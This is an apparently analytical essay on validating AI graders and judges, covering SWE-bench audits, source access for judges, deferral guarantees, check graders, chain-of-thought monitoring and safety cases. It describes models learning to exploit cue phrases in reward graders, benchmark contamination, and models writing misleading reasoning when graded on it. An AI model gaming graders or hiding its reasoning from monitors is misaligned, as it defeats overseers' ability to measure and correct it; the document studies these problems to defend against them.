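Test scripts can also be faulty, though they seem safer than labels because they don't depend on anyone's taste. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard coding benchmark, gives a model a description of a real software bug and runs hidden tests on its repair. OpenAI built this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each candidate from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests got through that review.

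The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description.

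The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% is the share of audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to be faulty, but the technology news site The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The true number of flawed problems could be higher, because nobody audited the problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of their tests might pass bad code.

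Even 16% is a serious problem when models are good. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Further progress would have had to come largely from problems that a model could solve only by guessing or by having seen the solution. OpenAI found signs that models had seen solutions. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible.

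OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, assuming that the 445 tasks neither review covered are mostly sound.

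Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 were broken, those models must have passed at least 105 of them, in some cases presumably because the tests were too lenient. An overseer therefore can't correct a model's score just by removing the broken tasks from its failures.

### Showing the source

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information, though one of them gave a price range per square foot. Without the passages, a judge found nothing wrong with this careful reply in three separate runs, but it caught the mistake when given them.

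On 1,100 claims with human labels, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it (guessing would score 0.5). The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the source than the cheapest judge was with it.

A correct reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. The table gives one judge's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

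| Shown along with the answer | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An accurate summary can include facts that the reference summary omits. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both the article and the reference, and 31% when it had only the article.

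Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance. Some of their results also depend on how they matched a judge's complaints to the errors that people had marked. The source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a generous matching method, but made no clear difference under a strict one. The results for the 1,100 claims needed no matching.

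Human labellers also need the source and time to use it. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Giving labellers extracts could save them a lot of reading, but the extracts have to be well chosen. When the researchers gave a judge the source for a different answer, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

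### Known answers and inserted errors

An overseer can also test the grader on tasks whose answers they know in advance. For example, an overseer who multiplies two large prime numbers knows the factors of the product, so they can mark an attempt to factor it even if they couldn't have found the factors themselves. The overseer can test labellers on the same tasks, which gives an error rate for the reference labels as well as for the grader. The main weakness is that tasks with a definite answer may not resemble the work the grader usually scores. The SWE-bench audits also show that a supposedly known answer can be wrong.

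Quality-change tests, such as inserting errors on purpose, work for a wider range of tasks. An overseer who can't judge a long proof can still reverse an inequality in one step and see whether the grader's score drops. They only need to know that the change makes the proof worse. The catch rate shows only how often the grader misses errors, so the overseer still has to measure false alarms some other way.

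Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Detectors that read a model's activations work almost perfectly on flawed programs from a model trained to write them on purpose. Wen and colleagues tried such a detector on wrong programs from their own model, which had only learned to get a high reward, and it did little better than guessing. A more realistic test would insert errors copied from real failures that took experts a long time to find.

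### Adjudication and second opinions

Expert adjudication, in which experienced reviewers settle disputed labels, corrects careless mistakes. It worked on SWE-bench Verified only on the second attempt, when the reviewers could concentrate on problems that a strong model kept failing. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers judged each task themselves before using the automated analysis.

If reviewers check only the answers on which the grader and the labels disagree, the grader's measured accuracy can rise but not fall, because a correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Any mistake that the labellers share with the grader stays hidden. The overseer should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the answers on which they agree. If reviewers find two verdicts reasonable, they should record both instead of voting for one.

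Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Tang and Qu used three models from three companies, but their majority vote found only 11% of the rejected labels. The safety judges in an earlier test sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. A different kind of tool may help more than another language model. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a small program that only checks whether one statement follows from another was given the source. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. But its performance was close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source.

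### When nobody can judge the work

When the work is beyond every expert, experts can't adjudicate the labels, and response sets can't be used either because people can't tell which verdicts are reasonable. Comparing graders of different origin can still reveal an error, since two contradictory verdicts on a factual question can't both be right, but nobody can tell which one is wrong. Access to the source still helps with any part of the work that a document or measurement can settle. For example, a person who can't evaluate a whole scientific report can still check whether it quotes its data correctly.

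Known answers and inserted errors are still fully usable, because the overseer knows the right verdict without having to judge the work. They can also show how quickly human labels become less accurate as tasks get harder. An overseer could give people 3, 30 and 300 minutes on tasks of increasing difficulty with known answers, and record how often they approve wrong answers. If people still often approve wrong answers after 300 minutes on the hardest tasks, human labels on even harder work deserve little trust.

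Applying the grader's error rate on known-answer tasks to harder work that nobody can check would still be an extrapolation. The overseer would have to assume that the grader makes mistakes about as often on both, and could not use labels to test that assumption.

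## Which uses can rest on a grader nobody fully understands?

Even with sound reference labels, an overseer still has to decide what to use a validated grader for. On one view, once a grader agrees with experts closely enough, anyone may use it on that kind of task, much as a shop may weigh anything on an approved scale. This saves work, since few users can afford 1,000 expert labels for every new purpose.

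On the other view, validation supports only a particular use of the grader on particular outputs. Safety engineers already argue this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. When the context changes, engineers have to make the argument again.

The narrower view fits graders better because a model trained on a grader's scores adapts to the grader, unlike goods weighed on a scale. The hypothetical grader with the rare flaw gives a good average after correction, but the same flaw could ruin a training run.

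### Four uses

| Use | Error it can bear | Pressure on the outputs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average | Large, if expert labels measure it | Little | Trusted labels |
| Ranking models | Moderate, if it affects every model equally | Developers choose versions that score well | Trusted labels for each model, one-feature edits, and attacks if developers gain from a high rank |
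| Deciding on release | Few bad outputs passed | Repeated attempts to pass, and users seeking harmful replies | Trusted labels, one-feature edits, searches for cues, attacks |
| Supplying reward | Random errors, but none that a model can learn to trigger | Constant | All five kinds, with new labels during training |

To estimate an average over a batch of outputs, an overseer needs only the grader's scores and trusted labels for some of those outputs. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to correct for the grader's bias, even if nobody has identified that bias. The other kinds of evidence may help the overseer choose a better grader, but the estimate is valid without them.

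A ranking is more easily distorted because one model may use a cue more than another. Suppose 52% of model A's answers are good and none contain the flawed grader's cue phrase, while 50% of model B's are good and 10% contain it. The grader passes 51.6% of A's answers and 55% of B's, so it ranks the worse model higher. B would rank above A if the phrase appeared in more than about 3% of B's answers. The overseer therefore needs labels for answers from both models, and should edit the stylistic features that differ between them to see whether the scores change.

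A release decision depends mostly on the bad outputs that the grader passes. Feng and colleagues' test covers the average rate of these, but users will look for the exceptions, so the overseer also needs to run attacks and search for cues that mislead the grader. Editing one feature at a time shows whether, for example, an apology can make the grader pass a harmful reply. Repeated testing also adds some risk, because a developer who submits enough borderline models will eventually get one through by chance.

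Providing the reward for training is the most demanding use of a grader. If a grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, it would pass 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so training would still favour good answers. But suppose a grader passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, even a terrible one, and passes excellent answers without the phrase only 90% of the time. The surest way to get a high reward is then to use the phrase in every answer. The overseer needs to find such errors in advance through attacks and searches, confirm them by editing one feature at a time, and collect fresh labels to catch the rest. Examining the internals is also worthwhile because a cue may show up there before it becomes common in the outputs.

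### A precedent from essay scoring

Testing companies faced a version of this problem long before language models were used as judges. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) describe the evidence needed to use automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. They ask whether the scorer fits the purpose of the assessment, whether its scores agree with human scores and relate as expected to independent measures, whether it works across tasks and test forms, and whether it is fair to subgroups.

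Their main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

They measure leniency by the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean automated score − mean human score) / standard deviation of human scores

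| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa and correlation with human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the agreement between two human readers | No more than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference, all test-takers | No more than 0.15 in either direction |
| Standardised mean difference, each subgroup | No more than 0.10 in either direction |

The flawed grader does well on these checks. For pass-or-fail verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa equals Cohen's kappa, which is 0.78 for this grader. The grader's correlation with the experts is also 0.78. It would fail the comparison with human readers only if agreement between two experts were above 0.88. The grader's average is 0.51 and the experts' is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.02.

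The subgroup check is the most likely to expose the cue phrase. If half of a group's answers are good, and the phrase appears in a share s of both the good and the bad ones, the grader's average for the group is 0.5 + 0.5s and the SMD is s. The group would breach the limit once the phrase appeared in more than 10% of its answers, even if nobody knew why. The check works only for groups that somebody has recorded. For AI outputs, useful groups might be the model that wrote the answer, its language, or the stage of training.

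Testing programmes still use measures such as exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's combination of automated and hand scoring, includes both among its metrics.

The thresholds are much less useful for outputs optimised against the grader. A correlation of 0.70 means the automated scores account for only about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). In an exam, much of the remainder is noise that test-takers can't control. A model in training gets a score for every attempt, so it can find any exploitable part of the remainder. None of the four thresholds limits the score of an answer designed to fool the grader, and an average over ordinary essays is weak evidence of how the grader would score such an answer.

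### Sending uncertain cases to people

Some safeguards work without anyone understanding the grader. One is to accept its verdict only when it is confident and send the other cases elsewhere. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, attach a guarantee to this for judges that compare two answers. The overseer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement α, and the method finds a confidence threshold λ for which

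P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that an unlucky set of labelled examples leads to a bad threshold.

To find λ, the overseer collects about 500 labelled pairs and starts with a very strict threshold. At each threshold, they count the disagreements among the judge's confident verdicts and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. They keep relaxing the threshold until the limit would exceed α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the judge is confident about 300 pairs. If it disagrees with people on 21 of them, the upper limit is about 9.3%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 25, the upper limit is about 10.8%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is only 8.3%.

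Jung and colleagues found that the confidence that judges reported was too high. They instead prompted each judge five times, each time with sample preferences from a different simulated annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Cheap judges went first and passed uncertain pairs to stronger ones. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the new method judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, close to the 90% it was designed for. Treating GPT-4's own probabilities as accurate met the target in 0.1% of trials.

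People would have had to judge the remaining 37% of pairs, which were harder for people as well. In a separate check with a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the pairs the judges declined, compared with 90.2% on the pairs they accepted.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones come from the same source. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold on some models' answers and tested it on other models', it still met the target more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging for ranking new models, but none of these models had been trained against the judge.

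A grader can also be confidently wrong. The flawed grader passes every answer that contains the phrase, so a confidence measure based on repeated runs would be highest on those answers. They make up 2% of the total and add only about one percentage point to the error rate, so the guarantee could hold even if the flaw remained.

If people review only the cases on which a grader's repeated runs disagree, they can miss most of its errors. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark each pupil's science answer as correct or incorrect ten times, and deferred answers on which the runs disagreed. As they tightened the rule, the share of answers that the model marked fell from 98.2% to 85.6%, and its accuracy on them rose from 77.4% to 81.1%. These figures imply that it had been right on only about half of the newly deferred answers, so the rule was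 good at finding uncertain cases. But nearly three-quarters of the errors made under the looser rule remained among the answers the model still marked. An overseer should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident cases.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, one system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach people. Nobody can tell from these counts how many serious cases the automated stages missed, but people could estimate the number by reading a random sample of the transcripts that people didn't see.

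### Keeping a second grader out of training

Another safeguard is a check grader, a second grader that scores the outputs but never supplies reward. If the training grader's scores rise while the check grader's stay flat or fall, the model may be exploiting something that only the training grader rewards.

The check grader has to make different mistakes from the training grader, and a different name or size doesn't ensure that. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training judges had learned from the reference judge, and the same trick fooled them all. The overseer also has to avoid choosing training runs by the check grader's score, because each such choice puts some optimisation pressure on the check grader and gradually turns it into a second training grader.

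OpenAI follows the same principle for its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. Monitors read this reasoning to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that models may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward also depends on that reasoning. The separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that some graders had seen the reasoning during the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects on monitoring.

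### Rescoring a fixed set

The easiest safeguard is to keep a fixed set of outputs and have the grader rescore them every month and whenever its version or prompt changes. This catches changes in severity like those Sunkavalli found between versions of essay judges. The overseer should first run the same version twice to measure ordinary variation.

Suppose a new version of the grader changes 14 verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, 12 from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably stricter. The set should also include old attacks and counterfactual pairs, because an update may bring back a repaired flaw. Rescoring the set can detect changes in the grader, but it can't detect that a model in training is learning to exploit a frozen grader, because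 the grader will keep giving the same answers the same scores.

### What developers have published

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the most relevant proposal from a developer, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

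The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should have agents and people check training data, tune graders to penalise models that exploit their tests, and keep models' reasoning hidden from graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a colleague who did not help write the case for a training run must write a dissent, that each senior reviewer can veto the run, and that auditors must have enough access to verify the case.

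Searching for a grader's failures and tuning the grader on them is sensible, but it doesn't show how many failures remain. A safety case for training would be more convincing if it also reported how often the same search finds planted cues.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be a large improvement but not enough for sufficiently advanced AI. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model. Westover expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and expects companies under pressure to carry on with a stamp of approval. The objection applies only partly to graders, because an overseer can measure error rates and the effort an attack takes, but has to use judgement about cues that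 no search has found.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public, which matches the use-specific view. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, plans to report on whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the published report, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

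Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index depends directly on automated grading, since Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. On this index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

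The share of work that Claude is rated as leading is an average, so it can tolerate a fair amount of error. The February figure was below 1%, which would be very unlikely if the raters often wrongly credited Claude with leading. With the same raters and similar work, such mistakes would add only about a percentage point to the August figure. But the work has changed, and more than 90% of it now involves AI at least as a collaborator, so there are probably many more cases near the boundary between collaborating and leading. Expert ratings of a random sample from each month would show how much of the rise is real. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

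### Moving the flawed grader from reporting to training

Suppose the developer of the flawed grader has used it only to report averages, corrected using the 1,000 labelled answers, and now wants to use it as a reward. The overseer should treat this as a new use and start with the evidence already available. Searching the labelled answers for phrases would reveal the cue, and edits that change only the cue would confirm its effect on scores.

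The developer could then retrain the grader with examples of bad answers that contain the phrase. Experts should label 1,000 new answers to test it, since the builders have studied the old ones. Suppose the repaired grader is right on 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones.

Before training starts, a separate team should attack the repaired grader using a fixed number of queries. If the team finds a method that makes the grader pass at least nine of ten new bad answers, the developer has to repair the grader again. Another team should search copies of the grader for planted cues, some appearing in as few as one in 1,000 answers, to show how strong the evidence is when a search finds nothing. If the weights are available, the overseer can also look for rare internal features that add a lot to the score.

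Some cue may survive all of this. Suppose one appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers and always earns a pass. Its odds of appearing double with each round of training, while half of all answers stay good. In every round, a check grader that is also 90% accurate, with independent errors, scores the same 5,000 random answers as the training grader. Training pauses if the gap between their pass rates has grown by 3 percentage points since the start. Experts also label 200 random answers per round, and the overseer uses these labels to test whether the training grader's true negative rate has fallen.

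| Round | Answers with the cue | Growth in the gap | Chance that the check grader triggers a pause | Chance that expert labels reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 1.5 points | 4% | 16% |
| 6 | 6% | 3.0 points | 48% | 40% |
| 7 | 11% | 5.6 points | Nearly 100% | 82% |
| 8 | 20% | 10.1 points | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The check grader is slightly better at catching the cue in rounds 6 and 7 and needs no labels, but it would miss the problem if it rewarded the same cue. The expert labels would still work, though they would raise a false alarm in about one round in 40. If either method raises an alarm, the developer should pause training while experts label several hundred more answers and compare them with answers from an earlier round. If quality has fallen, the developer should restore the earlier version of the model and repeat the search and the attack on the grader before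 continuing.

Approval to use a grader in training should specify the grader version, the model it may be used to train and the maximum number of training rounds. A developer who also wants to report the trained model's pass rate needs another labelled sample.
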